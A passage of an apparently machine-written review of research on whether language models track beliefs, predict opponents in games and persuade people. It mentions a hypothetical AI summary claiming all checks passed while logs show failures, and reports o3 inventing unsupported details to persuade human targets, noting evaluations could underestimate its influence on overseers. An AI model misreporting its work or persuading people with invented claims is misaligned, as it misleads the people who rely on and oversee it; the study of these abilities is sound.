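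In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on every combination of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. Training on FANToM's two-choice questions raised the model's score on them from 27% to 91.5%. The starting score was worse than guessing, so some of the gain may have come from reversing a consistent mistake. FANToM also has questions about the same conversations where the model must list the characters who know a fact or could answer a question. Its score on these fell from 43% to 40.9%. No combination of training sets made a significant difference on OpenToM, a dataset the researchers had kept for testing. The original model scored 59.2% on it, and the trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%.

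The Hi-ToM results were stranger, because training made the model better at four-level questions than at one-level ones. Before training, it scored 66% on questions with one level of belief and 34% on those with four. After training on questions with one to three levels, it scored 73% with one level and 94% with four. Sarangi and Salam suspected that it was exploiting some regularity in the stories. The rule that Zhong and colleagues later found is a likely candidate, since it works best on the most deeply nested questions.

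Zhong and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained the same model on ExploreToM. Its ExploreToM score rose from 62% to between 94% and 96%, depending on the training method, while its Hi-ToM score fell from 44% to about 35%. Hi-ToM has a shortcut of its own, so the fall doesn't directly measure a loss of theory of mind. But it shows that what the model learned from one set of belief stories didn't help it on another.

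They then trained the model on OpenToM, which had passed the audit, and compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the correct answers.

| Test | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | 46.4% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| OpenToM questions about beliefs about beliefs, after training only on simpler ones | 45.7% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
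| ToMATO, a different dataset that also passed | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| ExploreToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |

This seems to contradict Sarangi and Salam's title, since both teams used reinforcement learning on the same model. The training data may explain much of the difference, because all three of Sarangi and Salam's training sets failed the audit. But the transfer between datasets is modest. The gain on ToMATO is 2.9 points, and the larger gain is on ExploreToM, where a higher score might come from a shortcut. There is better evidence that the model learned to handle more complicated questions of a familiar type. These results also come from small models, and larger ones might generalise differently.

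Zhong and colleagues also made small edits that should reverse the answer, for instance changing "like" to "dislike". The score on OpenToM fell from 89.1% to 81.2% after reinforcement learning, and from 83.1% to 66.0% after supervised training. What matters is how often a model that was right about the original story was also right about the edited one. If $a$ is its accuracy on the originals and $c$ its accuracy on the edited versions, this share must be at least

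$$\frac{a+c-1}{a}$$

The minimum is 79% for reinforcement learning and 59% for supervised training, and would occur if the model got the edited version right for every story it had originally failed. Scoring pairs this way catches a model that gives the same answer to both versions, as GPT-3.5 did with the popcorn. It might not catch a model that has learned to look for words such as "dislike", so an edit that changes what a character can see would be a harder test.

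### From a story to a live person

A story includes the relevant facts and few others, and the question specifies whose belief to consider. With a live person, a system would have to notice for itself that the person had missed something or had found it out. Passing the test shows that a model can draw this kind of inference when asked, but not that it would do so unprompted during a task or adjust its behaviour accordingly.

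The answer key also depends on the character acting sensibly, but real people forget where they put things and sometimes look in the wrong place first. A good forecast would assign probability to several actions, as in the rock, paper, scissors example, but most story tests reward a single answer. If people often get the transparent-container story wrong, a model that always gave the official answer would predict their answers poorly.

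Failures can be more useful, because they suggest specific mistakes to look for. For example, an overseer might read an AI system's summary saying that all its checks passed, while the full log on the same screen shows that two failed. A system that made GPT-3.5's mistake with the popcorn would predict that the overseer believes the summary. Whether a current model would do so needs testing with that model and real overseers, because success on the standard stories has been a poor guide to performance on even slightly altered ones.

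*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can bring about beliefs through planning and action. GPT-5 scored higher than the human participants on the false-belief tasks, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower.

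## Predicting and playing against opponents with known rules

A game makes a model choose an action, unlike a story-based test. If the opponent is a simple program, researchers also know its rule, so they can calculate the probability of each of its moves and the best reply.

### Predicting a repeated move without beating it

Riemer and colleagues use "literal theory of mind" for the ability to predict what others will do, which they measure by prediction error, and "functional theory of mind" for the ability to adapt to them, which they measure by regret. We usually assume that the two go together in people, since anyone who notices that an opponent always plays rock will start playing paper. We can't assume this about a language model, because the forecast it gives when asked may not affect the move it chooses.

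In their simplest experiment, the opponent in rock, paper, scissors picked one move and repeated it for 100 rounds. The researchers prompted the model separately for its own move and for its forecast of the opponent's move. They also calculated the regret of an imaginary player who always made the best response to the model's forecasts. For comparison, they ran a small learning program that kept a table of which moves had worked well and counted the opponent's past moves.

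| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Regret per round | Regret per round if it had acted on its forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-keeping program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

The best reply to a repeated move wins 1 point every round and random play averages 0, so random play has a regret of 1. Llama-2 70B did hardly better than that, although it predicted nearly every move. The regret in the last column can be calculated from the forecasts. The best response to a wrong forecast ties or loses, so it scores 1 or 2 points less than a win, an average of 1.5. Llama-2 70B's forecasts were wrong 3.2% of the time, which gives a regret of $0.032\times 1.5=0.048$.

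Adding Mixtral's own forecast to its prompt didn't solve the problem. Its regret was 0.643, slightly worse than without the forecast. Riemer and colleagues also gave a newer model, Llama-3 70B Instruct, the move its opponent was about to make. Its regret was still 0.238, or 0.153 when the prompt also stressed maximising its reward.

The DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason before answering, showed the opposite pattern. It beat the repeated move more reliably than the table-keeping program did, but predicted only 63.7% of the moves. A player can beat a repeated move without predicting it by repeating whatever has just won. The model's success didn't extend to a tit-for-tat opponent, which responds to the other player's moves. Against that opponent in the same game, its regret was 0.906 and it predicted 38.6% of moves, close to guessing.

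Predicting an opponent's next move accurately may not be enough to play well when the opponent reacts to the player's moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the DeepSeek model predicted 88.9% of a tit-for-tat opponent's moves, yet its regret was 4.8 points a round. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat can confidently predict that the opponent will defect, but would have earned more by cooperating from the start.

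The term "functional theory of mind" claims too much for low regret, since the table-keeping program achieves low regret too. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they care whether a system adapts, not how. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses the same term for a stricter standard, which requires an agent to behave as though it has a model of what others know and want, updates that model from what it observes and uses it to decide. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the mismatch between forecasts and moves more neutrally, as one case of a wider "knowing-doing gap" in language models.

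### The gap in newer models

All the language models in the table are now old; Llama-2 dates from 2023. Newer models mostly do act on their forecasts in simple games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.4 mini in games with randomly drawn payoffs. With two actions to choose from, the model could have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of trials by playing the best response to its own stated beliefs. In somewhat larger games, it could have done so in 28.1% of trials.

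In a small pilot by Xie and colleagues, under each of three prompts, the full GPT-5.4 made 54 decisions and always chose the best response to the probability it had stated. Before training, when the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B had to match its opponent's move, the reply it named as best fitted its own forecast in only 394 of 1,000 decisions.

Once a model acts on its forecasts, its success depends much more on their accuracy. To test this, Xie and colleagues used opponents whose beliefs they could read directly.

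### Hide-and-seek with programs that form beliefs

In the game, a seeker and a hider each choose between two actions at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's payoffs are reversed. A match lasts 50 rounds, so scores run from −50 to 50, and a player who tossed a coin every round would average 0.

Some of the opponents follow simple rules. One favours a particular action, another learns which action brings rewards, and a third repeats its last action if it won and switches if it lost. The other opponents form explicit beliefs. A zero-order learner estimates how likely the other player is to choose each action. First- and second-order learners assume that the other player is a learner of a lower order and work out what such a player would expect and do.

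In each round $t$, the simulator records the probability $q_t$ that the program will choose action 1, and the probability $b_t$ that the program gives to the other player choosing action 1. Xie and colleagues could therefore score three things separately: the model's payoff in live matches, its forecasts of $q_t$ from recorded matches, and its reports of $b_t$. For a forecast $\hat q_t$, the error over $N$ decisions is

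$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_t(\hat q_t-q_t)^2$$

A perfect forecast scores 0 here even if the program's moves are partly random, because the forecast is compared with the program's actual probabilities rather than the move it made. This comparison isn't possible with people because their actual probabilities are unknown.

### Payoffs after training

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 9,600 decisions from its own earlier games against six programs, including the second-order learner. Each example paired a history with the action that would have won the next round. They later trained a version of the model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for predicting the program's action, naming the best reply and choosing that reply. The table gives average scores per match.

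| Model | Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Second-order learner | −13.5 | −14.4 |
| Fine-tuned | Second-order learner | +2.3 | −1.2 |
| Fine-tuned | GPT-5.4 | +1.9 | −14.7 |
| Reinforcement-learned | Repeats wins, changes losses | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| Reinforcement-learned | Second-order learner | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Reinforcement-learned | GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

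Fine-tuning raised the model's score against the second-order learner by 13 to 16 points, but only to about the level of random play. The untrained model won roughly 36% of rounds, so the learner was evidently exploiting some regularity in the model's play. The trained model was much harder to exploit, but it did little to exploit the learner. It resembles the player in the rock, paper, scissors example who practised until reaching equilibrium without learning anything about the opponent.

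Against GPT-5.4, which was not used in training, the fine-tuned model played about evenly as seeker. As hider, it did about as badly as it had against the second-order learner before training. So even its resistance to exploitation depended on the role and the opponent.

The reinforcement-learned model scored well against the program that repeats wins and changes losses, but this program has an unusual weakness. A player who alternates between the two actions, ignoring the opponent, wins every round after the first. Suppose the player is the seeker. If the last choices matched, the program lost and will change its action, so the seeker should change too. If they differed, the program won and will repeat its action, so the seeker can match it by changing. The same reasoning works for the hider. An untrained 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored exactly 48 against this program in all 20 of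 its matches in one condition, which is the score for losing one round and winning 49. The same model lost to the second-order learner, scoring −13.0 as seeker and −16.1 as hider.

Xie and colleagues have no matching scores from just before the reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much of these results it caused. But they tested the model at three points during training. Its seeker score against the simple rule-follower, one of the programs in the recorded games it trained on, rose from 29.6 to 38.3. Its hider score against GPT-5.4, a stronger opponent that was not in those games, fell from −7.3 to −17.5.

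### How a poor forecast can earn well

With only two actions, the best response depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls:

$$BR_{\text{seeker}}(\hat q_t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\hat q_t>\tfrac12\\ 0 & \text{if }\hat q_t<\tfrac12\end{cases}$$

Suppose the program has a 55% chance of choosing action 1. A seeker who forecasts 95% has a squared error of 0.16 but still makes the best choice and expects to gain 0.1 points. A seeker who forecasts 50% has a squared error of only 0.0025 but has no reason to prefer either action, and so earns less on average.

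Payoff alone is therefore weak evidence of how well a model forecasts in such a game. Another fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B also played better after training, and its forecast error in a test on six recorded ten-round games fell from 0.168 to 0.131, but always answering 50% would have given an error of 0.052. Its reports of the program's beliefs were also worse than always answering 50%. The sample was very small, and the researchers took the action forecasts from the model's confidence in each possible answer, so overconfidence may explain part of the error.

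Training directly on the probabilities worked much better, provided that the prompt described the opponent. Xie and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to state $q_t$, and each prompt gave the opponent program's type and settings. The error on new games fell from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for always answering 50%. In a further set of games, removing the description raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. The model had learned how a program of a given type would behave, but it was much worse at inferring the type from the moves.

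When the model was tested without a description, its error was 0.034 if further training had left the description out of half the examples, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of further training with descriptions throughout. Forecasts of the first- and second-order learners improved, but forecasts of the zero-order learner got worse. Against the second-order learner, the model was still not clearly better than a constant forecast of 50%. The test without a description is the relevant one for predicting people, because nobody can give a model a person's type and settings.

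Closing the knowing-doing gap does not fix bad forecasts either. In a separate reinforcement learning run, the model's stated forecast, best reply and final action agreed more than 99% of the time, but its forecasts were worse than always predicting 50%, with an error of 0.117 against 0.078.

### Supplying true and shuffled beliefs

To test whether GPT-5.4 could use correct information about its opponent, the researchers took 54 decisions from six recorded games and put a value for the program's belief $b_t$ into the prompt. GPT-5.4 chose the best action 66.7% of the time when given its own estimate and 96.3% of the time when given the true value from the simulator. The true value also reduced expected regret by 0.187 points per decision (95% interval 0.105 to 0.270).

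The improvement might have come from simply including a belief in the prompt, which may encourage a model to think about its opponent whatever the belief's value. To test this, the researchers also supplied shuffled beliefs, which were real values taken from other games. These had the same format and plausible values, but no connection with the current situation. Regret was 0.296 points lower with the true beliefs than with the shuffled ones, so the content of the beliefs mattered.

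Part of the 0.296 probably reflects harm from the shuffled beliefs, since a model that relies on a false value will choose badly. The comparison with GPT-5.4's own estimates is a fairer measure of how much correct information helps it.

Using a true belief in this game takes only one step, which is to do the opposite of what the program expects. If the program is seeking and expects the model to choose action 1, it will probably choose action 1, so the model should choose 0. If the program is hiding and expects action 1, it will probably choose 0, so the model should again choose 0. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule like this could produce the result. The result is therefore evidence that GPT-5.4 can use a belief, but not that it can reason through several layers of beliefs.

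An earlier test with a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning shows why the shuffled condition is needed. Replacing true beliefs with shuffled ones changed 62 of the model's 600 final actions, so it wasn't ignoring the information. But it chose the best action equally often with true and shuffled beliefs, and the true beliefs gave no clear advantage in forecasting.

GPT-5.4 was much weaker at working out beliefs for itself. In 24 recorded games with no description of the opponent, its belief reports had an error of 0.027, about twice that of a constant forecast. Asking it to state the program's belief as well as its next action did not reliably change GPT-5.4's action forecasts. Those forecasts had an error of 0.059, compared with 0.019 for a predictor trained on other games of the same kind and given the same observations. The histories evidently contained useful information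 that GPT-5.4 didn't extract, although the predictor had the advantage of training on similar games. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the exact rules, it calculated the program's probabilities almost perfectly in 52 of 54 cases.

All these results come from one game, and another game might favour different skills. The probability training used a single random seed, so repeating it could give somewhat different models. No people took part as opponents. The programs' beliefs are exact numbers that the simulator updates by a fixed formula, and a person's expectations may not work that way.

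### What reinforcement learning changes inside a small model

A model may also play better because it makes more use of information it already had. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, looked for this change in the internal activity of small language models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) as they learned tic-tac-toe. The models practised on single positions, and a program rewarded them for legal moves and for moves that a complete search of the game had identified as best. They never played an opponent in training, so the results don't bear directly on opponent models.

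The training greatly improved the models' choices, but their skill depended on how the researchers presented the board. The best model was 73% accurate with boards described in words and 44% accurate with boards drawn in text characters. When a position was rotated or reflected, it chose the corresponding move only a little over half the time.

Nagar and Tan then trained simple classifiers to read facts about the board from the model's activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 1 on whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, even before the model's training. On the strategic situation, such as a need to block, they scored 0.86 both before and after that training. Training made the stage of the game much more prominent in the middle of the network but added no detectable information about strategy. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model improved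 by relying more on what the prompt already made obvious.

The measurements support the claim about information better than the claim about reasoning. The researchers read the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote out its reasoning, so they could have missed any strategic analysis it did while writing. Strategic information was also fairly easy to read from the start, and the model may have learned to use it better.

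They also tested what the model used to choose its move. They took pairs of boards with different best moves and copied the model's activity from the first board into the model as it processed the second. Near the end of the network, this switched the model's choice to the first board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs. Activity from an unrelated board did so in only 12. Like the test with shuffled beliefs, this comparison shows that the effect came from the content of the inserted activity and not from the disturbance of inserting it.

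### People and language models against the same programs

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play against the same programs. In their inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, and the program is an employer that chooses whether to inspect. The program tracks the employee's choices and accounts for how its own choices affect what the employee expects. Some models played a second version in which they had to predict the employer's choice before making their own. The table shows the average payoff per round over 150 rounds.

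| Player | Ordinary prompt | Asked to predict first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| People | About 27 | Not tested | Not tested |

Sohail and colleagues attribute the benefit of the second prompt to better reasoning about the opponent's actions. Their own figures make this doubtful for Gemini and DeepSeek, whose payoffs rose a lot although their predictions were useless or worse. A simpler explanation, which fits DeepSeek well, is that having to make a prediction may have helped just by breaking a predictable habit. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek shirked in almost 99% of rounds, which is easy for an employer to anticipate. With the second prompt, it worked in 40% of rounds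 and changed its choice often.

The researchers also used rock, paper, scissors to test whether players could adjust to programs that reason to different depths. GPT-5 outscored people at every depth and did better as the programs reasoned more deeply, while people did slightly worse. However, the conditions favoured the model, which could see the last ten rounds and had no time limit, whereas people had to remember the history and choose within three seconds.

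To study how the players reasoned, Sohail and colleagues fitted several mathematical models of strategy to the players' choices. A model of recursive reasoning about the opponent described GPT-5 best, and they regard this as a signature of mentalising, or theory of mind. Wang and colleagues used an automated search to find programs that reproduce each player's behaviour in rock, paper, scissors. They similarly conclude that leading AI models keep more sophisticated models of their opponents than people do.

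Xie and colleagues object that a good fit doesn't establish how a language model computes its choices. Sohail and colleagues' results also suggest that the fit is loose. In the inspection game, GPT-5 changed its choice in 53% of rounds, while its best-fitting strategy predicted 43%. In rock, paper, scissors, players who more often adjusted correctly to their opponent didn't score reliably higher.

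GPT-5 and people both played against programs in these games, so GPT-5's advantage was not in predicting people. The employer in the inspection game comes closest to a human opponent, because the researchers set its parameters from earlier data on real players. GPT-5 did about as well against it as people did.

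## Persuading a rational program and persuading people

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared people with a language model, as Sohail and colleagues did, but also varied who was being persuaded. People and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 tried to persuade a program in one experiment and real people in two others. o3 had no training at this game, so the results concern the choice of test partner and not the effect of competitive training.

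The researchers wanted to measure planning theory of mind, the ability to plan how to change what someone does by using an understanding of what they believe and want. The Sally–Anne test doesn't require this, because a rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the right answer. Moore and colleagues call this kind of knowledge associative. Causal knowledge would include the reason for the rule, which is that Sally wants the marble and believes it is in the basket. Someone who knew that could also work out what to tell Sally to make her look in the box.

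### A game that punishes saying too much

A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, for instance on AI policy. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged three things: the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these effects, and the target doesn't know four of them. After eight messages from the persuader, the target chooses a proposal, and the persuader wins if the target chose the one the persuader wanted.

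Let $v_i$ be 1 if the target likes attribute $i$, −1 if it dislikes it and 0 if it is indifferent. Let $e_{p,i}$ be 1, −1 or 0 according to whether proposal $p$ raises the attribute, lowers it or has no effect. The target's score for a proposal counts only the set $K$ of facts it knows:

$$V(p)=\sum_{i:(p,i)\in K}v_i\,e_{p,i}$$

In the paper's worked example, the persuader wants A and the target starts out preferring C. The target likes faster development, safety and public trust, but it doesn't know that A speeds up development, that C reduces safety, or that B both speeds up development and raises public trust. The rules of the game imply that A and B start one point behind C, so we can set their scores to 0 and C's to 1.

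| Facts disclosed | A | B | C | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development, and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

When proposals tie, the program keeps the one it preferred first, so praising A isn't enough. Revealing everything to the program also fails, because it then learns that B suits it best. Moore and colleagues built all their games so that the persuader has to disclose two particular facts and hold back others.

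Suppose a persuader discloses $n$ facts at random, possibly repeating some. To win, it must hit both useful facts and neither of the two harmful ones, which happens with probability

$$P=\left(\frac79\right)^n\left[1-2\left(\frac67\right)^n+\left(\frac57\right)^n\right]$$

This is highest at six facts, where it reaches 7.5%.

In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and can win with a single message. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to find this out, normally by asking.

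### With a program as the target

The program in Experiment 1 answered questions truthfully but gave no information unless asked. It accepted every fact it received as true and ignored all other arguments. GPT-4o sorted the persuaders' messages into disclosures and questions, and fixed rules determined the program's replies and choices. Moore, Cooper and colleagues had already run this game with 124 people in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), and the new study compared o3's results with theirs.

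o3 succeeded in 6% of games when the target's states were hidden, and people succeeded in 29%. When the states were revealed, o3 succeeded in 65% and people in 22%. o3's 6% was statistically indistinguishable from the researchers' generous chance level of 10%. In the hidden condition, o3 disclosed an average of 5.3 facts, about twice as many as people did. Disclosing five facts at random would win 7.4% of games, so o3 did roughly as well as a persuader who ignored the target.

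One of the paper's sample dialogues shows how this could happen. o3 opened by praising its proposal for speeding up development and raising public trust. The program later stated its values, which rated both effects as negative. o3 then claimed that the proposal's effect on safety was much larger than its other effects. That claim was not among the facts of the game, and the program didn't change its choice.

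### With people as targets

In Experiment 2, people replaced the program as targets. They received assigned values and incomplete facts, and earned a dollar whenever they chose the best proposal for those values. In Experiment 3, targets acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey beforehand. Persuaders could therefore also try to change what the target cared about.

| Target | Persuader | Success, hidden | Success, revealed |
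|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

o3 significantly outperformed human persuaders in the revealed condition of both experiments with people, but its leads in the hidden condition could be due to chance. Even so, its position changed greatly. With the states hidden, it had been far behind people at persuading a program, and it was at least level with them at persuading other people.

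These percentages come from 184 of the 413 trials in Experiment 2. Another 47 were never finished, and the researchers excluded 182 because the target's first choice, before any messages, didn't follow from the assigned values. The check makes sense, since the game works as designed only if the target starts out preferring the right proposal. But a target who guessed among the three proposals would pass about a third of the time, and only about half of the targets in finished trials passed.

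The problem is worse in Experiment 3, which kept 146 of 422 trials. In the finished games with o3 as persuader, only a quarter of targets first chose the proposal that their survey answers implied, fewer than we would expect by chance. The survey was evidently a poor guide to what these people wanted, so we can learn little from this experiment about how well o3 used their values. The 94% is 17 successes in 18 games. When Moore and colleagues put the excluded games back in, o3's gain from the revealed information was no longer significant, but its lead over human persuaders became significant in both conditions. Some targets in the restored games may have favoured the persuader's proposal from the start.

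### What changed people's minds

For each game between a persuader and a person, the researchers also calculated what the program would have chosen given the same disclosures. In the hidden condition of Experiment 2, o3 persuaded 51% of people with disclosures that would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 34% and 2%. So neither o3 nor the human persuaders can have won mainly by selecting the right facts, the skill the game was designed to measure.

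Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can succeed without planning theory of mind. They suggest that o3 relies on learned associations between kinds of argument and their results, whereas people can also reason about the causes of someone's choices. They acknowledge several other possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that people volunteer information. In the hidden condition, o3 asked people with assigned values 0.4 questions per game, compared with 4.7 for the program. When a target says "I want whatever helps the environment", the hidden condition becomes much like the revealed one, which o3 was good at. But if o3 had used what people told it to pick the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the program too.

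The program's rule for ties explains more of the gap. In the worked example, a single fact makes A as good as C. The program stays with C, but a person can switch to A without apparently losing anything, perhaps to be agreeable. In 39% of the games in Experiment 2, people chose differently than the program would have, and in about half of those the two choices looked equally good on the facts disclosed. So much of the gap may come from how the researchers programmed the target rather than from any special skill at influencing people.

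In the other half, the person's choice was better than the program's would have been, judged by all nine facts. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that human error didn't cause o3's success. In the worked example, though, A is better than C for the target, so anyone talked out of C would benefit even if the argument was bad.

GPT-4o's mistakes may also have made the program look harder to persuade than it was. A person checked a sample of 74 messages and found that GPT-4o had missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed something.

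Still, o3 tried arguments that could never have persuaded the program. In one dialogue from Experiment 3, a person asked how a proposal for ocean energy would strengthen marine ecosystems. The game specified only that it would. o3 described slow, shielded turbines whose frames act as artificial reefs, and said 2% of revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. The person eventually chose that proposal. A single dialogue can't show how often invented details worked, but they are an obvious candidate for what the program was missing.

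The researchers also suggest that the amount of information o3 gave may have helped, but their own analysis offers little support for this. After controlling for the persuader and the condition, they found that longer messages were associated with less success in Experiment 2, and that the number of facts disclosed had no clear effect in either experiment with people.

o3 seems to have been able to influence a person without working out what that person knew and wanted. It may still have used knowledge of people in general, such as the kinds of detail they find reassuring. A language model could learn this in pretraining, but could not use it on a program that responds only to nine facts. An evaluator who tested o3 only with the program would therefore have badly underestimated its influence on people, including any who oversee it.

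### Whether the model couldn't plan or didn't ask

o3's failure in the hidden condition might reflect weak planning over several turns, since it had to ask questions, remember the answers and only then choose its facts. The 2025 study gives some evidence on this from an earlier reasoning model, o1-preview, which had a similar pattern of results. It succeeded in 78% of revealed games. Its hidden score is less certain, because the paper's comparisons imply 10% in one place and 18% in another.

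Moore and colleagues tried several changes to the hidden game, with 20 games for each. When they showed o1-preview an example of a successful game, it won 60%. When they replaced free conversation with a menu of three options (ask about knowledge, ask about values or disclose facts), it won 80%. So o1-preview could carry out a plan with several steps when the options were listed, but in ordinary conversation it often didn't ask the necessary questions.

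The menu also meant that GPT-4o no longer had to sort messages, so some of the improvement may have come from fewer misunderstandings. The menu didn't help every model. Models without reasoning training asked more questions in the altered games but won no more often, so their problem was using the answers.

The researchers argue that knowing to ask is essential to theory of mind because it shows awareness that other people may know and want different things. This is reasonable, but a model that shows an ability when given a menu doesn't wholly lack it. A low score in the original game is better evidence of what the model does unprompted than of what it could do with different instructions.

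A high score would also be ambiguous. In the worked example, a persuader who knows the target's values can mention what the target will like about A and dislike about C, and say nothing about B. A short script could ask the program two standard questions and apply this rule. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that doing better than random disclosure doesn't rule out such simple strategies, whether the persuader is a human or o3. The contrast between causal and associative understanding is one interpretation of the scores, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell how either kind of persuader chose what to say.

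### Changing beliefs by arranging what people see

o3 dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* tested GPT-5 on a related skill that involves no talking. The model directs characters and objects around a set of rooms to give the characters particular beliefs. To make Liam believe wrongly that Ava is in the break room, for example, it can let him see her there, send him out and then move her. The researchers also turned each task into written questions about a story in which the goal had already been achieved.

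Of the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, GPT-5 achieved the goal in 80% and answered all the matching questions correctly in 77%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered them all correctly in 81% but achieved the goal in only 48%. Even for GPT-5, the questions were a poor guide to success on individual tasks, since it achieved the goal in 74 of the 102 tasks where it got at least one question wrong.

GPT-5 can evidently plan a series of actions to change a belief, at least in this setting. But the characters go wherever the model sends them and believe whatever they see. The model doesn't have to find out what a character already thinks or wants, so the task is closer to the revealed condition of the persuasion game than to the hidden one. GPT-5 was also less consistent than people when the researchers moved the same goals to a different setting, such as a hotel or a military base.

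### Artificial targets that are too easy to persuade

The rational program was harder to persuade than people, but a language model playing the target can be easier to persuade than people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared five recent language models with a "naive" persuader that just repeats every turn that the claim under discussion is true or false. They tested all six persuaders on three artificial targets: an ordinary language model, a language model whose prompt also described how beliefs on the topic relate to one another, and a target that used a Bayesian network, which stores the target's beliefs as linked probabilities and updates them after each message.

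The naive persuader ranked second of six with the ordinary language model, first with the one that had the extra description, and last with the Bayesian network. Developers who rewarded a persuader for moving either language-model target might teach it to repeat itself. These targets also behaved oddly in other ways. In one pair of conversations about whether felons should regain the vote, the target with the extra description moved from 1% to 93% agreement when GPT-5 argued in favour, but stayed at 99% when GPT-5 argued against.

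GPT-5 changed real people's stated beliefs in the same study, but the researchers didn't try the naive persuader on people. It would be surprising if bare repetition worked as well as a leading model's arguments, though we can't be sure the Bayesian network's ranking is right. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, rated the network's responses about as human-like as real people's. But in a small test of how closely each target reproduced real people's final beliefs, the network did only slightly better than the two language models, with an average error of 0.143 compared with 0.145 for both.

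Simulated targets can also match people on average but respond differently to particular methods. *DiPS* (2026) describes persuasion agents that urge residents to evacuate, first with simulated residents and then with human participants playing the same characters. Overall acceptance rates were similar. But two simpler methods easily persuaded the simulated versions of two characters, Bob and Mary, whereas the paper's own method did substantially better when people played them. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a persuader got similar scores with human participants and with simulated clients based on those participants' descriptions of themselves. This is encouraging, but a language model judged both sets of conversations, and similar averages could still hide reversals like those for Bob and Mary.

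*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) advises researchers to stop simulated users from revealing everything they know at once, because such users would in effect turn a hidden condition into a revealed one. It also warns that agreement among several simulators is no substitute for a check against real people. For example, both language-model targets ranked the naive persuader near the top, but they probably shared the same weakness.

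## Predicting recorded human decisions before and after post-training

Researchers can test models on decisions that people have already made instead of on simulated ones. Comparing a model's forecasts before and after a stage of training shows how that stage changed them.

Post-training is the stage that researchers have studied most. A base model has only learned to continue text, and developers turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding answers that people prefer. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Eilam Shapira, Moshe Tennenholtz and Roi Reichart compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. The comparison tests whether a base model's ability to predict people survives further training, although that training isn't practice against opponents.

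The 10,050 human decisions came from four kinds of game. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, which may lose value each round. In persuasion, a seller tells the person about a product and the person decides whether to buy, over 20 rounds in which the seller can gain or lose a reputation for honesty. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and the person can accept an offer, reject it or trade with someone else. The matrix games are the prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Each matrix game lasts ten rounds.

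In all four, the human decisions were responses to moves made by language models or prepared with GPT-4. Most of the players didn't know this, though those in the matrix games knew they might face a machine.

### From token probabilities to a forecast

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The researchers gave each model the rules, the person's role and the history of the game, followed by an unfinished answer. They then compared the probabilities of the tokens that could complete it:

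$$p_{\text{accept}}=\frac{p(\text{“accept”})}{p(\text{“accept”})+p(\text{“reject”})}$$

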